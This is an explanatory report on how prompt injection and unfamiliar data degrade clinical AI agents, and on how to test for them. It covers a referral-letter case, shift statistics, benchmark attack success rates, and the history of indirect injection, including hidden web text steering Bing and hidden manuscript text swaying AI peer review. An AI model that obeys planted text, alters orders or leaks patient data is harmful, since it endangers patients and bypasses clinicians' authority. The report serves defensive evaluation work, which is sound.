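# Prompt injection and unfamiliar data in clinical AI agents: how each degrades behaviour, and how to test for it before deployment

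## What clinical AI agents do and what they read

A clinical AI agent is software that uses a language model to work through a medical task in several steps and can use tools. It may search a patient's record, write a note, or prepare an order for a drug or a test. Hospitals began using such agents in daily work in 2025 and 2026, mostly for summaries, messages and appointments. An agent's mistake can go straight into a patient's record or an order, whereas an ordinary chatbot's wrong answer stays on the screen until somebody acts on it. Much of what an agent reads also comes from people the hospital does not employ and may never have met.

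Two kinds of input can make an agent fail even though it did well on ordinary test cases. The first is input that someone has written or altered to steer the agent. A line of text in a letter or an altered image, for example, might lead it to recommend the wrong drug or disclose private data. Prompt injection is the best-known form of this. The second is input unlike anything the developers used to train and test the system, for example because the patients are younger, the hospital uses a different laboratory, or nobody thought to test that question. An attacker looks for weak spots and tries again when one is fixed. Failures on unfamiliar data happen by accident, and staff may not notice them.

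### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting the numbers inside it until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well. To answer a question, the model produces one piece, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Further training on examples of good answers and on people's ratings makes it follow instructions. A vision-language model also takes images, so it can work from a scan or a photographed letter.

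The model writes using only what it learned in training and the text and images it receives for the task. The hospital's instructions, the user's question and any documents arrive in one long sequence. Markers show the source of each part, and training teaches the model to treat the parts differently, but nothing guarantees that it will.

A language model can only produce text, so it cannot open a patient's record on its own. Engineers therefore give it a list of tools, with a description of each, and a fixed format for requesting one. A request in that format is a tool call. An ordinary program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the end of the text. The model then reads the longer text and either makes another request or gives its final answer. This loop makes the model an agent. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026), a review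 of 49 studies, uses a similar definition. It counts a system as an agent if a language model drives its planning and decisions and it can use tools, keep a memory or take actions. This excludes programs that follow hand-written rules and systems in which the model is not the main controller.

Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, set the loop out formally. *PhysicianBench* is a set of 100 test tasks that they adapted from real consultations between family doctors and specialists. At turn *t* the agent picks a tool call *a<sub>t</sub>* on the basis of its instruction and everything the tools have returned so far, *o<sub>1</sub>* to *o<sub>t−1</sub>*. The record then moves from its present state to the next:

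*s<sub>t+1</sub>* = *T*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*)

A search leaves the record unchanged, so *s<sub>t+1</sub>* equals *s<sub>t</sub>*, while a call that creates something, such as a medication order, changes it. The agent sees only the parts of the record it has asked for, never all of it. Because the history of the task goes back into the model at every turn, a document that the agent opened at its third step can still affect the order it writes at its thirtieth. Thirty steps is realistic, since the tasks need 27 tool calls on average and the twelve models that Liu and colleagues tried made between 16 and 42.

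The best of those models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. Newer models have since replaced it, so these figures are a poor guide to what an agent can do at the end of 2026. When Liu and colleagues compared the two strongest models, they found that most failures at the ordering stage came from agents that wrote the correct action in their note but never created the order. A test therefore has to check both what an agent writes about its work and what it has done.

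### The record and the documents added to it

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's or practice's digital file on a patient. It holds coded entries (diagnoses, drugs, laboratory values) alongside free text, scanned documents, images and messages. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of American hospitals and 91% of physicians had a certified EHR in 2024, compared with 9% and 17% in 2008. Outside programs can read and write many of these records through a common standard, FHIR, which the *PhysicianBench* agents also used.

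A hospital's staff write only part of its file on a patient. Epic, the leading American EHR vendor, runs a network through which hospitals and practices send one another records. The network carried 914 million records in June 2026, many to or from other vendors' systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's UGM 2026 preview*. Patients also write in the file. In 2024, 92% of US hospitals offered secure messaging between patients and staff, according to federal data cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*.

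A patient's record may be too long for a model to read at once, and much of it would be irrelevant to the task. Agents can instead use retrieval, in which a search program finds the passages that best match a query, by wording or by a numerical representation of meaning, and adds them to what the model reads before it answers. The same method supplies treatment guidelines and research papers, including ones published after the model's training ended. About 76% of the systems that Vatsal and colleagues reviewed had a fully working way to draw on outside knowledge. Retrieval makes answers more current and easier to check, but it also makes them depend on the contents of the collection being searched.

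### A referral letter, from arrival to order

In an invented case, a family doctor writes to a hospital's cardiology clinic about a 67-year-old woman with high blood pressure. A routine check has found atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm in which clots can form and cause a stroke. The doctor asks whether she should take an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood clot less easily. The letter arrives as a scan, with an image of her heart tracing attached. The clinic's AI agent has a standing instruction to prepare each new referral for the cardiologist.

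The agent reads the letter and the tracing. It calls up the patient's diagnoses, her current drugs and her latest kidney tests, since the dose of several anticoagulants depends on how well the kidneys work. It searches the notes for past bleeding and finds a discharge summary from another hospital, which mentions a bleeding stomach ulcer two years earlier. It also searches her messages and finds one in which she mentions taking ibuprofen for her knee. Taking ibuprofen with an anticoagulant makes bleeding more likely. The agent retrieves the passage on stroke prevention from a cardiology guideline and works out her score on the risk scale the guideline uses. It drafts a note that weighs the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding. It then prepares two orders, one for an anticoagulant and one for an ultrasound scan of the heart, and leaves them for the cardiologist to sign.

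Quite a lot of people could have had a hand in what it read:

| What the agent reads | Who could have written it |
|---|---|
| The standing instruction | The hospital's staff or the software vendor |
| The referral letter | The family doctor, a secretary or a dictation program; in principle, anyone who can send a document to the clinic |
| The image of the heart tracing | The recording machine, and anyone who scanned, cropped or forwarded the file |
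| Diagnoses, drug list, kidney tests | Clinicians, pharmacists and laboratory systems, here and elsewhere |
| Earlier notes | Clinicians, often starting from an AI draft of a recorded conversation, and so in part the patient |
| The other hospital's discharge summary | That hospital's staff and software |
| The patient's message | The patient, a relative who uses her account, or a chatbot that drafted it for her |
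| The guideline passage | A medical society, and whoever maintains the library; if the agent searches the open web, anyone |
| Its own earlier steps in the task | The agent, with any misreading it has already made |

The hospital and its vendor fully control only the standing instruction. They can also control the guideline library if someone maintains it. The clinic cannot vouch for everyone who wrote the remaining text, but it still needs that text because it included the ulcer and the ibuprofen.

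Reading the letter, searching the record and fetching the guideline leave the patient's file unchanged, although a search that uses an outside service sends its query outside the hospital. Saving the draft note adds it to the record, where the next clinician or agent to open the file may take it as established. The two orders go on the cardiologist's list of things to sign, and nothing reaches the patient until the cardiologist signs. That safeguard depends on how this clinic has set up its software. If the agent had permission to submit orders itself, the same tool call would send a prescription to the pharmacy.

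The case is invented but resembles real work. The *PhysicianBench* tasks come from electronic consultations of this type, in which a specialist answers a family doctor's question from the record without seeing the patient. Scale AI's *Introducing Scale for Hospital Operations* (2026), a vendor's announcement, lists triaging referrals and summarising records among the hospital jobs that AI should take on. In *Prompt injection attacks*, the British family doctor Armitage (2025) described an agent that would go further than the invented one by automatically processing incoming letters, arranging the tests and booking the appointments.

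### Hospital use in late 2026

Estimates of how many hospitals have agents depend heavily on who asks and what counts as an agent. For AI tools in general, the most reliable figures come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analysed a national survey of 2,203 hospitals from April to October 2025. It found that 81% used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI, the kind that produces text. The share using generative AI had been 32% a year earlier. The survey did not ask whether a tool worked in several steps or could act, so these figures don't show how many hospitals use agents.

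The two surveys of AI agent use give very different figures. In December 2025, HIT Consultant (2025) reported on interviews by KLAS, a firm that researches health software. Of more than 3,000 respondents, 17 mentioned agentic AI, and only one organisation was using it. Ten months later, *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that 28% of health organisations were running agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Some of that increase must be real growth, but some probably reflects how the later survey was done. It questioned 250 officials in charge of security and AI strategy, who are more likely than most to have agents to report, and it was conducted for Imprivata, a company that sells digital security. The 28% is therefore best taken as a high estimate. In the same survey, 72% of leaders said that AI tools or agents were going into use without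 formal approval from the IT department, which suggests that some hospitals could not give an exact count of their agents.

Documentation is furthest along. In the 2025 survey, 73% of hospitals used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, 34% used AI to write discharge summaries, and 33% used it to summarise charts for nursing handovers. Agents are now starting to do the same work. HLTH (2026), a health-technology events company, describes two at ECU Health in North Carolina. One summarises charts for the nurses who handle transfers between hospitals, and the other helps to plan discharges. In August 2026 Epic introduced Ergo Visit, which compiles information from the record and other sources for an outpatient appointment. It also has orders ready on the screen when the clinician gets to them, much as in the invented clinic. Hughes (2026) reports in *Epic targets outpatient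 visits with new AI tool* that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first health system to use it. Epic says four clinicians started using it on August 3.

The survey's 53% figure for scheduling mostly covers older uses, such as predicting which patients will miss an appointment. Agents that deal with patients directly are newer. According to KLAS Research's *Healthcare AI Update 2025* (2025), respondents most often reported using agentic AI for this purpose, to book appointments, gather information and remind people of overdue care. Advocate Health, according to HLTH, has agents that handle parts of the scheduling for drug infusions and message patients beforehand.

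Prior authorisation is the approval an American insurer may require before paying for a treatment. In 2025, 30% of hospitals used AI to generate requests for it. Epic is preparing software that also submits such paperwork. Its *Real Results Right Now* says the company's billing assistant will complete coding sessions and file appeals independently, within limits each organisation sets.

Hospitals have kept agents further from decisions about prescriptions. Advocate Health's pharmacy agent reads a patient's history, drugs and progress notes and writes a summary for the pharmacist who verifies the order. MUSC Health in South Carolina has extended a voice agent linked to its EHR into retail and specialty pharmacy work (Pennic, July 2026, *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent "Emily" to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy*). A pilot in Utah has gone further and tried having an AI system renew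 prescriptions.

Some hospitals do not give their agents access to the EHR. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent platform that Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan runs on a single machine inside its closed network. Its agents choose which hospital documents to read and answer questions that require counting across several of them. The developers have not yet connected the platform to the EHR but plan to do so next.

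In the United States, agents' connections are already spreading beyond the hospital's own software. Epic's agents have been able to look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications since October 2026 (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). The company plans links in both directions with outside agents in 2027 (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*), and developers are still arguing over which tasks the outside software may perform and who controls its access. Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, expects patients' own agents to start booking appointments for them, and says health systems must either block these agents or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*).

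## Mismatch between training and deployment

A training-deployment mismatch is any difference between the conditions in which developers trained and tested a system and those in which people use it. For example, when a hospital connects its agent to outside software, the agent starts to read material that its developers may never have tested it on. Some mismatches are harmless, but others make a good system perform badly, and the remedy depends on what has changed.

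### Kinds of change

Let *x* stand for everything the system reads about a patient and *y* for the correct answer, for example whether she has a certain disease. *P*(*x*, *y*) is how often each pair of input and answer occurs in the training data. There are two ways to split it up:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*) *P*(*x* | *y*)

*P*(*x*) is how common each kind of record is, *P*(*y*) is how common the disease is, and *P*(*y* | *x*), where the bar means "given", is how likely a patient with that record is to have the disease. A distribution shift is a change in any of these, and its usual names depend on which part changes and which stays the same.

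| Kind of change | What differs at deployment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of patients; a given record still means the same | Developers build a system on patients who are mostly over 70, and a clinic for young adults buys it |
| Label shift | How common the disease is; patients who have it look the same as before | A system from a cardiology clinic, where atrial fibrillation is common, screens healthy people at a pharmacy |
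| Concept shift | What a given record means | The laboratory replaces its troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, and a value that used to suggest a heart attack is now normal |
| New task or tools | What the system has to do, and so what counts as correct | A hospital lets an agent that used to summarise charts prepare drug orders |
| Arrival of an attacker | Somebody writes input in order to cause an error | A line in a referral letter steers the agent towards a particular drug |

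Under covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the right answer for each patient stays the same, so a perfect model would remain perfect. Real models do worse because they learned little about the patients who have become common. Concept shift is harder to handle because the relation between patient data and the right answer changes, so even a model that learned the old relation exactly will make errors.

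Several kinds of change often occur together in practice. *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (Zhang and Li, 2026) treats a record as the joint product of the patient's bodily state and the hospital's habits, such as which tests it orders and how its staff write notes. In this account, the outcome depends only on the bodily state. A move to another hospital can therefore change what a record implies about the patient, as well as how it is written. If one hospital measures lactate in everyone and another only in patients who look very ill, the presence of a lactate result is a warning sign only at the second. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "compositional shift" for several changes at once, and gives the example of a clinician who asks about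 a new drug in a new patient population.

### What an alarm means when the disease is rare

Label shift is the easiest kind to work through with numbers. Take a system with a sensitivity of 80%, so that it flags 80 of every 100 patients who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, so that it correctly leaves alone 90 of every 100 who don't. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its alarms that are correct:

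PPV = *Se* · *π* / [*Se* · *π* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *π*)]

*Se* is the sensitivity, *Sp* the specificity and *π* the share of patients with the disease. For 1,000 patients the formula works out like this:

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| PPV | 160 / 240 = 67% | 16 / 114 = 14% |
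| Patients classified correctly | 88% | 90% |

If an agent drafts an order for every alarm, one order in three is unnecessary at the first site and six in seven at the second. The usual headline figures would not reveal this. Overall accuracy is slightly higher at the second site, because a larger share of patients there are healthy and the system is better at recognising healthy patients than sick ones. The AUC stays the same, because it compares patients who have the disease with patients who don't, regardless of how many there are of each.

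A hospital that knows how common the disease is among its own patients can correct for the change. An alarm multiplies the odds of disease by 8 (80% divided by 10%) at both sites, from 1:4 to 2:1 at the first and from 1:49 to about 1:6 at the second. The hospital can then raise the threshold for an alarm or show clinicians the corrected probability. This method assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at both sites, but they often differ because a screening population tends to have earlier and milder cases, which are harder to detect. The method also can't correct for a concept shift, for which the hospital needs new cases with known outcomes.

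### Average error and worst-case error

Three quantities distinguish the failures this report covers. We write *f* for the whole agent and *f*(*x*) for its answer or action on input *x*.

*R*<sub>train</sub> = E<sub>*P*</sub>[ *ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *y*) ]

*R*<sub>dep</sub> = E<sub>*Q*</sub>[ *ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *y*) ]

*R*<sub>attack</sub> = E<sub>*Q*</sub>[ max<sub>*a* ∈ *A*(*x*)</sub> *ℓ*(*f*(*x* + *a*), *y*) ]

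The loss *ℓ* is 0 if the agent's output is acceptable and 1 if it is wrong, although a hospital could also weight errors by the harm they do. E is the average over cases as they occur in the training data (*P*) or at the site where people use the agent (*Q*). The first quantity is the expected error on data like the training data, and the second is the expected error in use. In the third, *A*(*x*) is the set of insertions an attacker could make in the input *x*, and *x* + *a* is the input with one of those insertions, *a*, added. "Max" means that the attacker picks the most damaging insertion for each patient.

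The contents of *A*(*x*) depend on the attacker's access. Someone who can send the clinic a letter can add a paragraph to that letter but can't alter a laboratory value. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) makes a similar distinction between the prompt, which describes the task, and the data appended to it, where an adversary can add instructions. The definition also requires the right answer *y* to stay right after the insertion, because otherwise the agent might be right to change its answer. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) had a clinical panel check this for a sample of *MedMisBench*, a set of medical questions with false claims added. The original answer still held in 84% of the reviews.

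A low *R*<sub>train</sub> guarantees little about *R*<sub>dep</sub>. Suppose an agent errs on 2% of training-like cases. At the new site 95% of patients resemble those cases and 5% are children, of whom the training data contained none. Then

*R*<sub>dep</sub> = 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × *r*

where *r* is the error rate on children. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so *R*<sub>dep</sub> lies between 1.9% and 6.9%, and at the upper end the agent is wrong about every child. If all the patients were of a new kind, *R*<sub>dep</sub> could reach 100%.

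In general, *R*<sub>dep</sub> ≤ *R*<sub>train</sub> + *D*(*P*, *Q*), where *D* is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any one group of cases. In the example of the children, *D* is 0.05. For real records, the inequality is usually no help. If every record has its hospital's name in the header, records with the new hospital's name have probability 1 at the new site and 0 in the training data. *D* is then 1, whether or not the new site also has a disease that was absent from the training data, and the inequality gives an upper limit of at least 100% on the error rate.

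*R*<sub>attack</sub> can be very high even when the patients haven't changed. For example, an odd phrase might make the agent leave drug allergies out of its summary, but appear by accident in only one record in a million. This failure adds at most 0.000001 to either average. An attacker who can put the phrase into any letter raises *R*<sub>attack</sub> to 1, because the maximum doesn't depend on how rare an input is.

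Models that perform similarly on ordinary questions can differ a lot under attack. Zhou and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83.5% of the unaltered questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 81.3%, but a single false claim overturned 65.0% of Gemini's correct answers and 36.1% of GPT-5.4's. A high task completion rate isn't good evidence that an agent resists attacks either. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, but 26.3% of the attacks on it succeeded. Such figures are lower bounds on the worst case, because testers can try only a limited number of insertions and can't be sure they have found the worst one.

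### Is prompt injection a distribution shift?

Prompt injection can reasonably be seen as a mismatch between training and deployment. An attacker who adds text to incoming letters changes the distribution of letters by introducing a kind that was rare in training. Defences against injection also fail in the way that other models fail on unfamiliar data. *PIArena* (2026), which compares defences across many tests, found that those that work on one benchmark often fail on others. If injection is a mismatch of this kind, the remedy is to put attacks into the training data, and this works up to a point. OpenAI built an attacker model, GPT-Red, used its injections to train GPT-5.6, and reported that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks.

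But a new hospital's patients would be the same whichever model it had bought, whereas an attacker's inputs depend on the model's weak spots. In the notation above, each attack method produces its own distribution of inputs, and *R*<sub>attack</sub> is the error of *f* on whichever distribution is worst for it. Retraining the model changes which distribution that is. A model's resistance to GPT-Red is therefore better evidence about GPT-Red's attacks than about anyone else's. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, since a fixed list of attacks tests whether a defence recognises known injections but doesn't show whether it still works once an attacker rewords them. According to *LocalAlign* (2026), two well-known training defences, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, train models on templated or handmade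 injections. Classical adversarial training instead searches for inputs that raise the model's error.

Prompt injection is also more likely to succeed when an attacker can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt 78.6% of attacks had succeeded. By contrast, 200 unfamiliar patients would give the hospital a more precise estimate of its error rate without raising that rate.

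An attack need not look unusual. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) studied teams of medical agents and found that existing defences miss injections that read like ordinary clinical text. A detector that looks for unusual inputs would miss these injections and block many unusual but harmless letters.

Any one fixed attack is a distribution shift, and developers can test for it as they would for any other. But the term is misleading if people conclude from it that more representative data would solve the problem. A sample of a hospital's real records, however large, provides an estimate of *R*<sub>dep</sub> but almost no information about *R*<sub>attack</sub>.

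Hardening a model against attack does not prepare it for every natural change. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), which covers deep learning generally, reports that training against worst-case alterations also protects a model against random noise. That protection fails when natural changes differ in type from the alterations used in training. For example, an agent that ignores every planted instruction can still misread results from the new troponin test.

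### Are all clinical data out of distribution?

The terms used to describe shift come from models trained for one task on one set of patients. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that these terms fit general language models badly. A model that predicts sepsis from one group of hospitals' records fits those records too closely (overfitting) and gets worse as patients and practice diverge from them (drift). Staff can expect this decline and monitor each model for it. But nobody trained a general language model to write discharge summaries for a particular population, so it has no original population to drift from. Most, perhaps all, clinical tasks were outside its training data from the start, yet it does many of them capably.

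Kellogg and colleagues therefore propose capability-based monitoring. A hospital would group its tasks by the ability they rely on, such as summarising or translating, and monitor each group's errors together. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to write consultation notes, discharge instructions and summaries of hospital stays. Staff flag a few omissions in each task, too few to show a pattern. Reviewing the omissions together shows that they occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and one fix works for all three tasks.

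Pooling error counts across tasks makes a shared fault easier to detect, but it can hide a fault in a single task. Suppose three tasks each produce 1,000 outputs a month with an error rate of 1%, which is 10 errors per task, give or take about 3 by chance. A shared fault that raises the rate to 1.5% adds only 5 errors to each task, which is easy to miss. It adds 15 to the combined total of 30, which normally varies by 5 or 6, so the pooled figures show the fault fairly clearly. If a fault instead doubles the errors in one task from 10 to 20, the change is obvious in that task's figures but easy to miss in the total, which rises from 30 to 40. A concept shift like the new troponin test would probably follow this second pattern, since only tasks that interpret the value would go wrong.

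An input is out of distribution only relative to some reference data, and the model's original training text is just one possible reference. Wang and colleagues define the term separately for each stage of training. A request in an unusual format may resemble the general text used in the first stage but none of the examples that later taught the model to follow instructions. If the model fails on such a request, the problem is in following instructions, and more medical knowledge won't fix it. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) instead defines shift relative to the mechanism the model uses to solve a task, partly because the training data are often inaccessible.

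For a hospital, the natural reference is the set of cases on which it tested the agent, because it knows what those cases were and bases its confidence in the agent on them. *P* in the formulas can stand for these test cases just as well as for the training data. The predictive-value example doesn't depend on training. If a system has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 2% of patients have the disease, 14% of its alarms will be correct.

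Kellogg and colleagues accept much of this. They expect a language model to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict, and they say that overfitting now happens in prompts, context and workflow. They also want separate monitoring for very high-risk uses, such as treatment recommendations with no clinician in the loop. They do show that a hospital shouldn't assume a steady decline in performance and can't compare its patients with training data it has never seen, but they give no reason to skip testing on local patients.

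### Are models easier to steer on unfamiliar cases?

The two failures might make each other worse. A model trained on little data about a rare disease or a new drug has less information with which to contradict a false claim, so attacks might succeed most often on the patients for whom the agent is already least reliable. Testing this would require familiar and unfamiliar cases, each with and without an attack, to see whether the attack adds more errors to the unfamiliar ones. No published experiment appears to have done this with a clinical agent. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) added misleading sentences to 8,627 medical questions and varied the type of claim and its supposed source, but didn't examine how familiar the case was. The *MedMisBench* results hint at such an effect, since false claims overturned an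 average of 46.4% of correct answers to questions from MedQA, a standard medical exam set, and 74.9% on a much harder set. But hard questions aren't necessarily unfamiliar, and more of the correct answers to them are probably lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn.

The closest test, *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), asked models about news events from before and after the end of their training data and gave them a passage that supported a false answer. The prompt told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed if the two conflicted. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 42.7% of the older events and 92.0% of the newer ones, and o4-mini did so for 33.9% and 80.5%. Three other models adopted about 80% of the false answers on older events and between 89% and 94% on newer ones.

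The two groups of events also differ in topic and difficulty, which could explain some of the gap, so it is useful to compare questions within the older group. For those events, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 91.6% of the false answers to questions it couldn't answer unaided, which implies about 63% for questions it could. The corresponding figures for Llama 4 Maverick are 92.8% and about 70%. The passages contained false content but no instructions, so these results don't show that a planted command works better on unfamiliar data.

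An older study, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), is closer to medicine. It altered facts in documents on six subjects, one of which was drug doses (249 questions). For every 10 points of extra confidence a model had in its own answer, its preference for the document's answer fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a method for weighing a model's memory against a document and found that it helps when the model knows the subject. On the drug doses, the models' own answers were wrong more than half the time. The method reduced errors there for one model family, but no setting brought the risk down to a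 low level.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that familiarity always protects a model from false statements. Five models answered 450 questions about subjects that ranged from obscure to famous. When the question came with a false statement, four of the models followed it at least 94% of the time, even for famous subjects. Fame helped across all five models only when the model had already committed to an answer. In that case, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false statement for 85% of the obscure subjects and 54% of the famous ones. These findings are consistent with the news results, because Lai and Huang's prompt explicitly told the models to consult their own knowledge. When Lai and Huang instead told o4-mini to check the passage and then answer from it, the model accepted 87.0% of the false answers even on older events. A clinical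 agent usually reads the letter before it has formed any view of the patient, so it may be very easy to mislead, and about equally so on common and rare diseases.

A change in an agent's tasks may matter more than a change in its patients. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that defences against injection work less well when a user's request leaves more to outside content. In a clinic, "renew her amlodipine at the same dose" specifies both the action and the details. "Deal with this letter" and a standing instruction to prepare every new referral both let the document determine what the agent does. Moving an agent from specific requests to open-ended ones therefore makes an attack easier, even if the hospital's patients and the model stay the same.

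Research on image classifiers that predates current language models is mixed on whether resistance to attacks holds up when the data changes. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained models to withstand attacks and found that the resistance carried over to kinds of images the models had never seen. How similar the images looked had little to do with how well it carried over. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found that changing images without changing their meaning could drastically alter how well trained models withstood attacks, even after retraining on the changed images.

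There is firmer evidence that training a model to resist attacks can make it worse on unfamiliar material. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, two fairly small open models, that developers had trained to resist injection. On harmless questions about topics missing from the defence training data, accuracy fell by up to 40%. The models had also learned to treat text late in the input as suspect, since the attacks in their training data tended to appear there. Given two harmless questions in a row from a general knowledge test, one defended Llama model refused the second 90% of the time, compared with 4% for the undefended version. A clinical agent with this habit could ignore the last document in a long record because of its position.

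## Prompt injection in clinical text and images

Prompt injection exploits the fact that language models cannot reliably identify who wrote a piece of text. An attacker places text, or an image that contains text, in the model's input, and the model acts on it as if it came from someone entitled to give instructions. The defended models that Li and colleagues tested had learned to treat whatever came late in the input as untrustworthy, which is a poor substitute for identifying who wrote it.

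### How the problem got its name

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to write something else, and GPT-3 followed it instead of translating it. The next day the programmer Simon Willison proposed calling this "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed, and Willison saw that all these products had the same weakness. That month a recruitment company released a Twitter bot built on GPT-3, and users soon made it reveal its instructions and post a political threat.

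In these early cases the attacker talked to the model directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that a model which searches the web or reads email also takes in text from people who never talk to it. They put instructions on web pages and found that Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, followed them when a visitor asked about the page, even when the visitor could not see the instructions. They called this indirect prompt injection and listed other routes for it, including emails, shared program code and images. They also warned that a planted instruction could spread like a computer worm if one person's email assistant read it and sent it on to others.

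### Why a model follows planted text

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. If a hospital website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types in the surname box, a visitor can type SQL there and the database will run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never runs the surname as a command.

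Willison hoped that language models could one day work like this, with one slot for instructions and another for data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he admitted he knew of no reliable fix. By April 2023 he thought separate slots would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build with the current kind of model.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection. Programmers can make a database treat commands differently from values. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they only predict the next piece of text, and the clinic's standing instruction and the referral letter both feed into that prediction.

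*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats the markers around each part of the input as good engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal activity of several models to see how much the markers matter. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five markers in turn, which were those for the system's instructions, the user's words, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and a tool's output. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical under every marker, the classifier could learn only from the marker's effect on that activity.

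They next gave one of the models a conversation about gardening that included some of its own reasoning. The classifier identified the reasoning as such with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% when they removed all the markers and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in the marker for a user's words, so the wording outweighed the marker. In three models, text written like a user's request but marked as a tool's output still registered mostly as the user's words, with probabilities between 79% and 88%.

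Attacks that cause more of this confusion succeed more often. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the planted text caused the least confusion and 70% where it caused the most. Another test makes it less likely that this is a coincidence of how the attacks were written. When Ye and colleagues rephrased planted text to keep its argument but remove the style it was imitating, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

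Clinical agents can't simply be trained to ignore every request in a document, because acting on legitimate requests is part of their job. Doctors write referral letters to make requests, and a hospital doctor may use a discharge summary to ask the family doctor to repeat a blood test in two weeks. The agent therefore has to judge whether the writer is entitled to make that particular request, and the text often doesn't contain enough information to decide.

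Hospitals also keep much of this text for years. According to *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), which tests safeguards for healthcare agents, tampering with stored data can become prompt injection because the software builds its prompts from that data. An intruder can use SQL injection to change a note in a patient's file, and every agent that later opens the file will read the altered note.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and their neighbours

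| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Writes to the model as its user | A patient gets a booking agent to reveal its hidden instructions |
| Indirect injection | Puts text or an image in material that the model reads while serving someone else | A line in a referral letter changes the order that an agent drafts |
| Jailbreaking | As a user, gets round the rules that the developer trained into the model | Somebody gets a chatbot to explain how to make an illegal drug |
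| Data poisoning | Corrupts the data that developers use to train a model | Somebody slips false drug advice into a set of training examples |

*MPIB* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in medicine, separates direct from indirect injection in much the same way, and its indirect injections come through retrieved documents. Medical peer review provides a clear example of indirect injection. Some reviewers use language models although journals forbid it, and an author can hide text in a manuscript to get a favourable review from the model. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (2026) tested this on three models with versions of a urology paper, some with deliberate flaws.

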